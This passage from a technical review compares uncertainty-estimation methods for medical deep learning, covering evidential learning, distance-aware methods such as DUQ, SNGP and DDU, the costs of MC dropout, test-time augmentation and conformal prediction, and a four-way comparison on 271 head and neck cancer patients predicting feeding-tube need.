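S also does not depend on the true risk. At the ideal solution, a patient with a risk of 99% and one with a risk of 50% have the same u if both resemble the training patients. If u does rank errors among familiar patients, that can only be because the network has not reached this solution. Shen and colleagues tested the main prediction by training on increasingly large samples. Test accuracy rose, while the mutual information of the Dirichlet distributions stayed almost constant.

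The derivation applies directly to two families of evidential methods, belief matching and posterior networks. It also covers the part of reverse-KL prior networks that deals with familiar inputs, though these networks train on unusual inputs as well. For squared-error losses, Shen and colleagues prove that a fixed target exists, but it has no simple formula. They also apply the KL term to the whole Dirichlet distribution, whereas Sensoy and colleagues first remove the evidence for the true class.

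The loss of Sensoy and colleagues sums both terms over the training cases, so copying every case leaves the best weights unchanged. Osband and colleagues raised the same objection to dropout. For patients with a true risk of 50%, the loss at λ = 1 is lowest with evidence of about 0.12 for each class, which gives a u of 0.89. At λ = 0.012, it is lowest with evidence of about 20 for each class, which gives a u of 0.05. Neither result depends on the number of such patients in the training data.

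The proof does not cover methods that train one network to imitate many, or Fisher-EDL, a variant whose likelihood depends on the network's own output.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) defines a reference distribution for the uncertainty a network should report. It is the distribution of predictions for one patient when the network is retrained many times, each time on a new training set of the same size from the same population. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on who happened to be in the training set. For example, if the prediction is simply the relapse rate among similar patients in the training set, and the true rate is 70%, the reference standard deviation is 0.10 with 20 similar patients and 0.03 with 200. The ideal evidential output at λ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of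 0.13 in both cases.

Setting λ to one divided by the number of similar patients would come close to the reference. But if a hospital has 200 patients with one tumour type and 20 with another, a single λ can't suit both, and clinicians most need the warning for the rarer type.

Shen and colleagues attribute the fault to using one fixed set of weights. They train 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training images, and then train a single network to reproduce the spread of the 100 networks' predictions. On two collections of small photographs, the final network was among the best at detecting both errors and unusual inputs, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as data increased. Prediction takes only one pass, but a developer has to train 101 networks first.

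### Can the score still detect unusual inputs?

An uncertainty score that is wrong in absolute terms may still rank patients usefully. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unusual inputs requires only that they score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues also accept that evidential networks can detect unusual inputs. These networks give familiar images a large total strength and, ideally, give unfamiliar images a small one.

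The loss constrains the network only on its training images, so the uncertainty it reports on other images depends partly on luck. In a simple two-dimensional test by Shen and colleagues, belief matching could not distinguish regions with training data from regions without any. Three other methods did better. Two used a density model, and the third also trained on unusual examples.

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller defence of u. They accept that it doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, but argue that it instead measures what they call distributional uncertainty, which is how spread out the class probabilities are for a given input and a fixed network. When S is large, the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution is about (K − 1)/(2S), so it rises and falls with u. In their tests, u also rose as they corrupted images more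 severely.

Their results support evidential training in general more strongly than they support u. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated its test images from photographs of house numbers, using the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). With the original evidential method, u reached 0.791 and the network's highest class probability reached 0.789. Their own version raised these to 0.926 and 0.893. When the unusual images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, u reached only 0.854, compared with 0.883 for the highest class probability. A developer who has trained an evidential network should therefore test the highest class probability before relying on u.

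*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, treats the method as a useful heuristic and not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. It adds an entropy term and stops training early to keep the predicted distribution from collapsing to a point.

### Training cases with no evidence

Zero evidence is the right output for a patient unlike any the network has seen. During training, however, it can prevent the network from learning about such a patient. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, show this with the chain rule. Let o(k) be the raw output that the activation function turns into evidence. Then

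∂loss/∂o(k) = ∂loss/∂α(k) × ∂e(k)/∂o(k)

With ReLU, the evidence and the last factor are both zero whenever o(k) is negative. If every raw output is negative, the case produces no gradient, whatever its label. Smoother functions such as the exponential never reach zero, but their gradient shrinks along with the evidence. The KL term doesn't help, because it only reduces evidence for wrong classes.

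Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four images of handwritten digits. A softmax network soon classified all four correctly. An evidential network with ReLU still classified only two correctly after 100 iterations, because its evidence for the others had dropped to zero. On CIFAR-100, a ReLU network with the squared-error loss reached an accuracy of about 36%, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network.

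Their remedy adds a loss term, weighted by u, that raises the true class's raw output while it is negative. The term has the most weight when there is no evidence. In their main comparison, the choice of activation function mattered more than the new term. On CIFAR-100 with a logarithmic loss, accuracy was 55.5% with ReLU, 75.8% with the exponential function, and 76.0% when the new term was added to the exponential.

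With a strong KL penalty (λ = 1), accuracy fell to 34.3% without the new term but stayed at about 70% with it. The network without the term still had the lower calibration error, 1.6% against 26.4%, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many images, and this low confidence matched its low accuracy. Choosing λ by calibration error alone would therefore have selected the less accurate network.

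This problem matters for small clinical datasets because difficult and rare cases are the most likely to end up with no evidence. If the network doesn't learn from them in training, the labels that are hardest to replace are wasted. Developers can check for this by counting the training patients with a u close to 1.

### Why measure distance from the training patients?

A standard classifier's confidence depends on distance from the boundary between classes, not on distance from the training data. If a patient's features give a raw output of 0.85 in favour of relapse, the predicted probability is 70%. For another patient whose features are all three times as large, the last layer (ignoring its constant term) gives 2.55, or 93%. The network is more confident about the second patient, even though that patient may be unlike anyone in the training set.

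Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) derive what a cautious network should do instead. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, they assume that nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs and look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. The answer is a weighted average:

p(y | x) = P(familiar) × p(y | x, familiar) + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

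If the network predicts a 90% relapse risk for a scan that has a 50% chance of being familiar, the cautious prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, assuming a 50% risk if the scan is unfamiliar. This calculation requires a measure of familiarity, and distance from the training data is the natural candidate.

Distance between raw images is a poor measure of how unusual a scan is, because moving a scan sideways by a few pixels changes most of the values even though the anatomy is the same. Distance between features, which are the numbers in the network's later layers, should reflect content better. But training for classification rewards only features that separate the classes. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call the resulting problem feature collapse, in which the network maps unusual inputs to the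 same features as ordinary ones.

When only the first of two measurements predicts the label, a network can classify well while ignoring the second. It then doesn't distinguish a patient with an extreme value of the second measurement from a normal one. A clinician would want to know about that value if the measurement is medical, but the network is right to ignore a measurement such as the temperature on a distant planet. The network can't learn from the labels alone whether the second measurement is medically relevant.

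Distance methods therefore add a constraint that keeps distances in feature space roughly in line with distances between inputs. For a feature extractor h and positive constants L₁ and L₂,

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit keeps tiny changes in the image from causing large changes in those features.

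### Three ways to build distance in

**DUQ.** Deterministic uncertainty quantification, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one centroid per class, a point that represents the typical features of that class. The score for class c is

K(c) = exp(−‖W(c)f(x) − m(c)‖² / (2nσ²))

where f(x) is the feature vector, W(c) is a learned matrix, m(c) is the centroid, n is the centroid's length as a vector of numbers, and σ sets how fast the score falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and a low highest score means high uncertainty. The scores don't have to add up to one, so a patient can have 0.05 for relapse and 0.04 for no relapse, which a softmax layer would turn into roughly 50% each.

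During training, each centroid is a moving average of its class's features. A penalty on the gradient of the summed scores discourages the network from responding too strongly or too weakly to changes in the image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that penalizing overly weak responses was essential, but they call their explanation for this speculative, because the penalty doesn't affect how the network responds to changes at right angles to the gradient.

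The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu, Lin and colleagues changes both the hidden layers and the output layer. It requires a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalisation rescales a weight matrix whenever it can stretch a vector by more than a set factor. If each correction changes by at most a fraction a of the change in its input, the distance between two inputs after L blocks is between (1 − a)^L and (1 + a)^L times the original distance. With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, those limits are about 0.001 and 58. The guarantee is therefore very loose in a deep network, and the case for the method depends mainly on experiments.

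The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. It compares the patient's features with those of the training patients, using a similarity that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance. Far from all training patients, the raw outputs return towards zero and their variance rises, so the class probabilities move towards equality. The approximation passes the features through 1,024 random cosine functions, collected in a vector Φ, and then uses

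variance for class k = Φᵀ [I + Σ p(i,k)(1 − p(i,k)) Φ(i)Φ(i)ᵀ]⁻¹ Φ, with the sum over training cases i.

Each training patient adds a term to the sum, so the variance falls as similar patients accumulate. Neither the evidential u nor the spread from dropout at a fixed rate has this property. Liu, Lin and colleagues also give a running-average update for training in batches, but its result depends more on the batch size than on the number of patients. A team with a small dataset would therefore do better to compute the full sum once at the end.

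On CIFAR-10, SNGP separated test images from images of house numbers with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.990. A deep ensemble of ten networks reached 0.964, and an ordinary network 0.781. Against CIFAR-100 images, the three methods scored 0.905, 0.888 and 0.835 respectively. The Gaussian process without spectral normalisation scored 0.976 on house numbers and 0.887 on CIFAR-100, so both components contributed.

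**DDU.** Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method keeps the softmax layer and adds only spectral normalisation and small changes to the residual network. After training, they fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The density of a new patient's features is

q(z) = Σ w(c) N(z; μ(c), Σ(c)), with the sum over classes,

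where w(c) is the share of class c in the training data, and μ(c) and Σ(c) are the mean and covariance of its features. A low density signals epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output signals aleatoric uncertainty.

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that DUQ can't tell an ambiguous patient from an unfamiliar one, because a patient halfway between two class centroids is far from both, just like a patient who resembles neither class. They tested their own method on handwritten digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took arbitrary values on pictures of clothing, which feature density separated from the digits. As the training set grew, density rose and entropy stayed about the same, as expected from the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Density failed to separate the clothing in two older network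 designs without residual connections or spectral normalisation.

They also compared all three methods after training on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for separating test images from three other collections:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
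| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Deep ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DUQ did worse on all three datasets than the uncertainty score that an ordinary network already provides. SNGP had a large advantage on house-number images in its developers' own tests, but that advantage disappeared in this comparison, which suggests that such results depend heavily on how well each team trains the baseline. DDU roughly matched the ensemble using a single network.

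### Practical limits of distance

All these comparisons test how well methods detect images unlike the training data, but a hospital's model makes most of its errors on patients who look ordinary. Distance from the training data is of little use for identifying those errors. Mukhoti and colleagues found that clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, so a clinic using DDU would still need the softmax output to find ambiguous cases.

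The constraint on distances can also cause false alarms. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that it forces a network to represent changes unrelated to the label, which can reduce accuracy. A new CT reconstruction kernel, for example, may move every patient's features away from the training data even if diagnosis is no harder.

Feature density is also hard to estimate from few patients. A covariance matrix for 64 features contains 2,080 separate values. With 47 high-risk patients, as in the thymic tumour dataset, the estimated matrix has no inverse, which the density formula requires. The developer must reduce the number of features or simplify the matrix, and each choice changes which patients count as unusual.

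Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested deterministic methods on images that changed gradually instead of coming from a different collection, and extended the methods to segmenting whole scenes. The methods worked on these larger tasks and detected unusual inputs well, but their uncertainty was poorly calibrated as the images drifted away from the training data. Gradual drift is the more likely problem in a hospital, where scanners age and protocols change. A large distance from the training data can reveal a scan of the wrong body part, but a clinician can't tell from a moderately raised distance how much less reliable the prediction is.

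## What does each method cost in training, computing time and labelled data?

The table shows what extra training, computation per prediction and labelled patients each method needs if a team already has a finished softmax model. The conformal prediction row is for the split version, with scores from a single forward pass.

| Method | Extra training | Forward passes per patient | Memory | Changes to an existing model | Labelled cases withheld from training |
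|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | None if training already used dropout | Often 20 to 50, sometimes hundreds | One network, plus working memory for parallel passes | Dropout stays on at test time | None |
| TTA | None | One per version of the image, from about 5 to hundreds | As for MC dropout | None | None |
| Conformal prediction | None | 1 | One network and a list of scores | None | A calibration set, often 15% to 33% of the data |
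| Evidential learning | One full run | 1 | One network | New output function and loss | None |
| Distance methods | One full run, several times slower for DUQ | 1 | One network plus class centroids or covariances; about double in training for DUQ | New output layer, constrained hidden layers, or both | None |
| Five-member ensemble | Four more full runs | 5 | Five stored networks | None; the existing model can be one of the five | None |

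"None" in the last column applies only to computing the score. To set a cutoff on dropout entropy or test whether it detects errors, a clinic also needs labelled data from patients outside the training set.

### A budget for repeated passes

Suppose a 3D network takes half a second to process one CT scan. The computing time, with passes run one after another, is then:

| | 1 pass | 50 passes | 300 passes |
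|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 0.5 seconds | 25 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 patients in a day | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 50 minutes |
| A study of 271 patients | 2 minutes | 1.9 hours | 11.3 hours |

The last column matches the 300 passes that Dohopolski, Wang and colleagues used for both dropout and TTA in *Uncertainty estimations methods for a deep learning model* (2022) to predict which patients would need a feeding tube. A doctor planning weeks of radiotherapy can wait two and a half minutes for such a prediction. But *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) notes that a hundredfold increase in computing can rule out MC dropout for monitoring the heart or brain, where new signals keep arriving. According to *PULSE* (2026), which presents a one-pass method for models that turn one medical image into another, even 20 dropout passes or five ensemble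 members can be too much for a clinical imaging workstation.

More passes mainly make the estimate of the spread more precise. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from T passes has a relative error of about 1/√(2(T − 1)). *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, reports errors of about 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for five ensemble members. The same formula gives 10% for 50 passes and 4% for 300, so going from 50 to 300 takes six times the computing for a modest gain. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty methods for two-class models, found much the same results with 50, 200 and 500 dropout passes.

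A team can choose the number of passes after training. It could run 300 passes once on its validation patients and check whether the first 50 rank the patients by uncertainty in nearly the same order as all 300.

### Passes can run in parallel

No pass needs the result of another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process several copies of a scan, each with its own dropout mask or alteration, as one batch, and several GPUs can share the work. Gal and Ghahramani point out that running the passes at the same time takes no longer than one ordinary pass.

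Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, calls this parallelization trivial but still estimates that sampling multiplies the computing by 20 to 100. Each copy of the input in a batch also takes up memory, which soon runs short with 3D scans. Even with 2D retinal photographs, Maganti split 30 dropout passes into batches of five to fit the GPU's memory.

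The number of passes is only a rough guide to computing time. Maganti measured 0.08 seconds per photograph for one pass, 0.86 for six TTA versions, 2.65 for 30 dropout passes and 3.90 for a five-member ensemble. Five ordinary passes should have taken about 0.4 seconds, so most of the ensemble's time probably went on something else, such as loading the networks. In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), five dropout passes over the CIFAR-10 test images took 13.7 seconds and a five-member ensemble took 13.3, as expected from equal numbers of passes.

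### Why dropout in the last layer costs little

If a network has dropout only in its last layer, all the earlier layers produce the same image features in every pass. The computer can calculate these features once, store them and repeat only the last layer:

time for T passes = time for the features + T × time for the last layer

Suppose that in a half-second pass, computing the features takes 0.495 seconds and the last layer takes 0.005. If the features are computed once and only the last layer is repeated, 300 passes take about 2 seconds instead of 150. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) uses a similar shortcut, storing an intermediate result and applying dropout only in the later layers. The spread of the predictions then doesn't include uncertainty about the stored features. Test-time augmentation has no equivalent shortcut, because altering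 the image changes the features from the first layer onwards.

Maganti could have stored the network's features and rerun only the last layers, since the only dropout layer comes just before the final convolution. But 30 dropout passes took 33 times as long as one, which suggests that the code reran the whole network each time. Maganti found test-time augmentation about three times faster than dropout, but storing the features might well have made dropout the faster method.

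### One pass can follow expensive training

DUQ, the centroid method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, shows how a method can move its cost from prediction to training. In 2020 they reported these times for one epoch (one run through the training data) on CIFAR-10, with a 1080 Ti GPU:

| Model | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 21 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 27 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 103 |
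| Five-member ensemble | 105 |

DUQ took 25% longer than softmax at test time and was about four times as fast as the ensemble. But with the gradient penalty, it took almost as long to train as the ensemble. The penalty depends on how the class scores change with each pixel, so every training step has to calculate those gradients and then differentiate them again. Over the full 75 epochs, training would take about 2.1 hours for DUQ and 26 minutes for softmax.

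Leaving out the penalty saves most of that time, but DUQ then separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers less well than an ordinary softmax network, with an AUC of 0.861 compared with 0.906. With the penalty, DUQ reached 0.927. The developer must also choose the penalty's strength, and each value tried requires another training run.

The difference persists on newer hardware. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports timings on photographs of dog breeds with a V100 GPU. A training epoch took 36 seconds for softmax, 37 for evidential learning and 248 for DUQ. DUQ needed 27.3 GB of memory, and the other two needed 12.3 GB. DUQ has a separate matrix for each class, so its overhead should be smaller with two classes than with many. Each of the three methods took 52 seconds to make predictions. DAEDL, an evidential variant that also estimates feature density, took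 264 seconds, so even a deterministic method can be slow at test time.

### Adding a method or retraining the model

A hospital with a finished model can add TTA without changing the weights. It can also add conformal prediction if it has labelled data from patients not used in training. MC dropout is equally simple if the model already has dropout layers. If it doesn't, a developer can insert dropout at test time, as Wong and colleagues did with their pretrained brain tumour network. They interpret the resulting spread in predictions as sensitivity to losing some of the network's features, not as samples from a Bayesian posterior. They also cite a study by Ledda and colleagues (2023), in which inserted dropout was competitive with dropout used in training once the uncertainty had been rescaled.

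Averaging over dropout passes or augmented images can change the predictions, and test-time augmentation sometimes makes them much worse. A hospital can avoid this by keeping the prediction from the ordinary pass and using the repeated passes only for the uncertainty score, so the accuracy it has already measured still applies.

Evidential learning, DUQ and SNGP all require retraining, which may change a model's accuracy. DDU fits its densities after training, but it relies on spectral normalisation during training. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured accuracies of 94.1% with softmax, 94.2% with DUQ without the penalty and 93.2% with it. An ensemble of softmax networks reached 95.2%, so its extra training improved the predictions.

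The losses can be far larger. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* reports 58.3% accuracy for softmax, 44.4% for evidential learning and 6.7% for DUQ. The DUQ model seems to have failed to train, and a two-class task should be much easier. But Dohopolski and colleagues' evidential model also did worse than their original model, with a test AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.72. Patients benefit only if the better uncertainty score makes up for such a loss.

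Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. Gheiji and colleagues froze the other layers where necessary so that every exercise in their tutorial would run on a free GPU. This works well for evidential learning, which changes only the output and the loss, but not for distance methods that need to change the features, because the frozen layers produce those features.

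### Labelled patients may cost more than computing

In a small clinical dataset, patients with a known outcome are often the scarcest resource. The feeding tube study had 271 patients, with about 80% (217) for training and validation and 20% (54) for testing. Setting aside 50 of those 217 for calibration would cut the number left for building the model by 23%, to 167. Since 42% of the study's patients had the outcome, the number with the outcome available for building the model would fall from about 91 to 70.

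How much this harms the model depends on how quickly it is still improving with more data. If the error due to having few patients is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, that error grows by 14%. A team can measure the effect by training one model with the 50 patients and one without them, then comparing both on the same test set.

Computing time is easier to obtain than patient data. Under the assumptions above, running 300 passes for all 271 patients takes one night. The thymic tumour dataset grew by roughly nine patients a year, and at that pace replacing 50 patients would take more than five years.

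Setting aside 50 patients is modest by the usual standards. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, gives 25% to 33% of the data as the common choice, or 68 to 89 of the 271 patients. It also cites advice to use about 15% to 30%, or 41 to 81 patients. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) reports that 1,000 is often enough in practice, which is nearly four times the whole dataset.

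The calibration patients can also come from the test set. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, built intervals for radiotherapy doses in head and neck cancer. They used 200 patients for training and 40 for validation, and split another 100 equally between calibration and testing. This left the training set intact but halved the test set, and the measured coverage varied by several percentage points between random splits. For an accuracy of 75%, moving half of 54 test patients to calibration raises the standard error from 5.9 to 8.3 percentage points.

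The team needs to set aside the 50 labels for calibration if the clinic wants prediction sets with a coverage guarantee. If the clinic only wants to rank patients by uncertainty, conformal credibility based on the standard score and one pooled calibration set adds nothing to softmax confidence. Conformal prediction requires fewer additional labelled patients if the team would have set some aside anyway to choose a cutoff for dropout or TTA, but using the same patients for both purposes weakens the guarantee.

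### Buying labels back with computing

Some versions of conformal prediction use every labelled patient for both training and calibration, but they need more training runs. Full conformal prediction keeps the same guarantee as the split version. It retrains the model for each new case and each possible label (*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, 2024). With two labels and a network that takes two hours to train, each new patient would require four hours of training.

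Cross-conformal prediction is much cheaper. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the 217 patients into five groups.
2. Train five networks, each on four of the groups.
3. Score each patient's true label with the network that did not train on that patient.
4. For a new patient, score each possible label with all five networks. Compare each network's score with those of the group it did not train on, and count the patients whose score is at least as high.
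5. Add up the five counts for each label. The p-value is one plus this total, divided by 218.

A team that has run fivefold cross-validation on these patients already has the five networks and needs no further training. Each new patient takes five passes, as with a five-member ensemble.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates place cross-conformal prediction and two related methods, CV+ and jackknife+, between the split and full versions. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* states that cross-conformal prediction has no provable coverage guarantee. For numerical predictions, jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%, but it trains one network per patient left out, or 217 networks here. CV+ needs only a few networks, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning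 Algorithms* (2024) gives its lower limit as 1 − 2α − √(2/n), which is about 70% with 217 patients and a target of 90%. Actual coverage may be well above these limits, but the team would need separate test patients to measure it.

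## What did the four-way comparison on 271 head and neck cancer patients find?

Dohopolski and colleagues tested all four families of methods on data from 271 patients with head and neck cancer at a single institution. The network predicted which patients would need a feeding tube during radiotherapy. Radiation to the mouth and throat can make eating very difficult, and if nobody foresees the need for a tube, treatment may have to pause. Such delays are associated with worse survival. But placing a tube is a surgical procedure that can reduce quality of life, so a false alarm also does harm. Doctors therefore need to know the model's sensitivity and specificity as well as its AUC.

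### One prediction, four uncertainty scores

The outcome was feeding tube placement, or weight loss of at least 10% in patients who declined a tube. It occurred in 42% of patients. For each patient, the network received the CT scan used to plan treatment, a cone-beam CT scan taken during treatment, and the radiation dose map. Dohopolski and colleagues cropped these 3D images to 150 × 80 × 80 voxels around the mouth, throat and oesophagus. They used ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, and initialized it with weights from MedicalNet, a collection of networks pretrained on 3D medical scans.

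The same group had already studied these patients in *Use of deep learning to predict the need for aggressive nutritional supplementation* (Dohopolski, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In that study, an image network had an AUC of 0.73, logistic regression on 16 clinical features had 0.69, and the two combined had 0.75. The uncertainty study used only the images.

| Method | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
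| MC dropout | 300 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.05 in every convolutional layer | Entropy |
| TTA | 300 versions of the images, each with one to three random alterations (shift, rotation or blur) | Entropy |
| Conformal prediction | The split version, from an open-source library | Credibility |
| Evidential learning | A second network with the same training settings but an added KL term in the loss | The uncertainty u |

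The paper does not specify whether the alterations applied to all three images. If they blurred the dose map, some of the disagreement under TTA may not reflect uncertainty about the patient.

Dohopolski and colleagues ranked the validation patients by uncertainty and set cutoffs between the 30th and 90th percentiles. A cutoff at the 40th percentile retains the 40% of validation patients with the lowest uncertainty. They then applied the same value to the test patients, so the share of test patients retained can differ from 40%. With 54 patients in each group, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. For credibility, they used fixed cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.90 instead of percentiles.

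The study also combined dropout, TTA and credibility in two voting rules. The majority rule retained a patient if at least two of the three scores passed their cutoffs, and the strict rule required all three.

### Which methods improved the AUC?

The original network had an AUC of 0.72 on both the validation and the test patients. The evidential network had 0.69 on the validation patients and 0.67 on the test patients. Dohopolski and colleagues looked for the cutoff at which the AUC among retained validation patients was 10% above the network's own baseline:

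| Rule | Validation patients retained at a 10% gain in AUC | Retained test patients with the outcome, average over cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Gain not reached | 45% |
| TTA | 30–35% | 37% |
| Credibility | Gain not reached | 43% |
| Evidential u | About 40% | 43% |
| Two of three scores agree | 30–35% | 42% |
| All three scores agree | 30–35% | 37% |

On the test patients, the AUC began to rise sooner, when about 80% of them remained, and it was lower among the patients each method marked as uncertain. Higher uncertainty therefore went with worse predictions outside the validation group too, but a clinic would have to refer most of its patients to get the 10% gain seen in validation.

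Evidential learning retained the most patients at that point, but it had the lowest target. A 10% gain meant rising from 0.69 to 0.76 for the evidential network and from 0.72 to 0.79 for the original network. Adding clinical features to the image network had already produced an AUC of 0.75 with no patients referred. A clinic would gain little by switching to a weaker network and referring 60% of its patients to reach 0.76. Dohopolski and colleagues acknowledge the different baselines. They could have applied dropout, TTA and conformal prediction to the evidential network too, but chose not to because it performed worse.

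### Sensitivity rose, but often at the expense of specificity

In the test patients, sensitivity rose for most methods as the cutoff became stricter. Negative predictive value rose for every method in both the validation and test patients, while positive predictive value hardly changed except with evidential learning. Specificity often fell. In the validation patients, sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions for all four methods, with sensitivity dropping below the baseline for TTA and evidential learning.

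Higher sensitivity among retained patients does not prove that an uncertainty score detects errors. In this invented example, a clinic retains half of 100 patients:

| | All 100 | 50 retained | 50 referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome whom the model flags | 28 of 40 | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Patients without it whom the model clears | 36 of 60 | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% | 55% |
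| Specificity | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Negative predictive value | 75% | 83% | 70% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The score in this example does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones, since 64% of predictions are correct in both halves. Sensitivity and negative predictive value rise only because the model flags a larger share of the retained patients. The test results for dropout and credibility look similar, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity in their uncertain groups. Dohopolski and colleagues did not report selective risk, the share of retained predictions that are wrong, which would show how far this effect explains the results. They also did not measure calibration, unlike a later study of models for radiotherapy side effects in the abstract book of the European radiotherapy society (ESTRO, 2026).

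The training loss may have contributed to this pattern. It gave class 1, presumably the patients with the outcome, twice the weight of class 0. For patients with a true risk r, the predicted probability that minimises such a loss is

p = 2r/(1 + r)

A prediction of 80% then corresponds to a true risk of 67%, and a prediction of 20% to a true risk of 11%. The two predictions have the same softmax confidence and entropy, but the model would be correct for 67% of the patients it flags at that level and 89% of those it clears. A single uncertainty cutoff for both will therefore be too lenient with positive predictions. A developer could correct this by converting the probabilities back to true risks before computing entropy, or by setting separate cutoffs for flagged and cleared patients.

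The proportion of patients who had the outcome also affects the predictive values. Of the test patients retained with TTA, 37% had the outcome, compared with 42% overall. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%, that difference alone would raise the negative predictive value from 73% to 77%.

### Does agreement between methods help?

Voting raised AUC and sensitivity without a notable loss of specificity or positive predictive value. Dohopolski and colleagues regard this as the most promising result, and they had not seen anyone combine uncertainty methods this way before. They recommend that teams with small datasets evaluate several methods before using a model in the clinic.

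Voting in effect combines the methods' scores into a new one. Suppose all three methods give a patient an uncertainty percentile and use the same cutoff. The majority rule keeps the patient if the middle percentile is below the cutoff, and the strict rule keeps the patient if the highest percentile is below it. With a cutoff at the 40th percentile, the majority rule would keep a patient at the 20th, 35th and 70th percentiles, but the strict rule would not.

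How much voting can add depends on how often the methods disagree. If each score passes 60% of patients and the three are independent, requiring a patient to pass all three retains 22% of patients, and requiring at least two retains 65%. If the scores rank patients identically, both rules retain the same 60% as any one score, and voting adds nothing. Dohopolski and colleagues did not report how far the three retained groups overlapped, but any team that tries voting can count the overlap in a few minutes.

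A large overlap is likely because all three scores came from one set of trained weights. With two classes and the usual conformal score, credibility ranks patients in the same order as softmax confidence, apart from ties. Entropy over dropout passes or altered images depends on the averaged probability, which will often be close to the probability from one ordinary pass. The dropout rate was also low. In a single layer, a rate of 0.05 produces about a fifth of the variance of a rate of 0.2 with the same weights, although the effect of dropout in every convolutional layer adds up over a deep network.

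Dohopolski and colleagues present dropout as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and TTA as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which would make the two complementary. But experiments by Kahl and colleagues suggest that the spread of TTA predictions behaves much like a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) accepts this interpretation.

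Some results suggest that the dropout and TTA scores differed. In the validation patients, sensitivity rose with dropout and fell with TTA as the cutoffs became stricter, so the two methods cannot have retained exactly the same patients. In the test set, 45% of the patients retained by dropout had the outcome, compared with 37% of those retained by TTA, but in a retained group of 22 that is a difference of only two patients.

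### How precise are the results?

The paper describes most of its results as trends and does not state the number of test patients. It reports fivefold cross-validation, with roughly 80% of patients used for training and validation and 20% for testing. A single test group of 20% would have 54 patients, about 23 of them with the outcome. If each fold instead served once as the test group, the results cover all 271 patients.

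A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUC from the AUC itself, A, the number of patients with the outcome, n₁, and the number without it, n₀. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, uses it to check whether 193 patients are enough:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

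Q₁ = A/(2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

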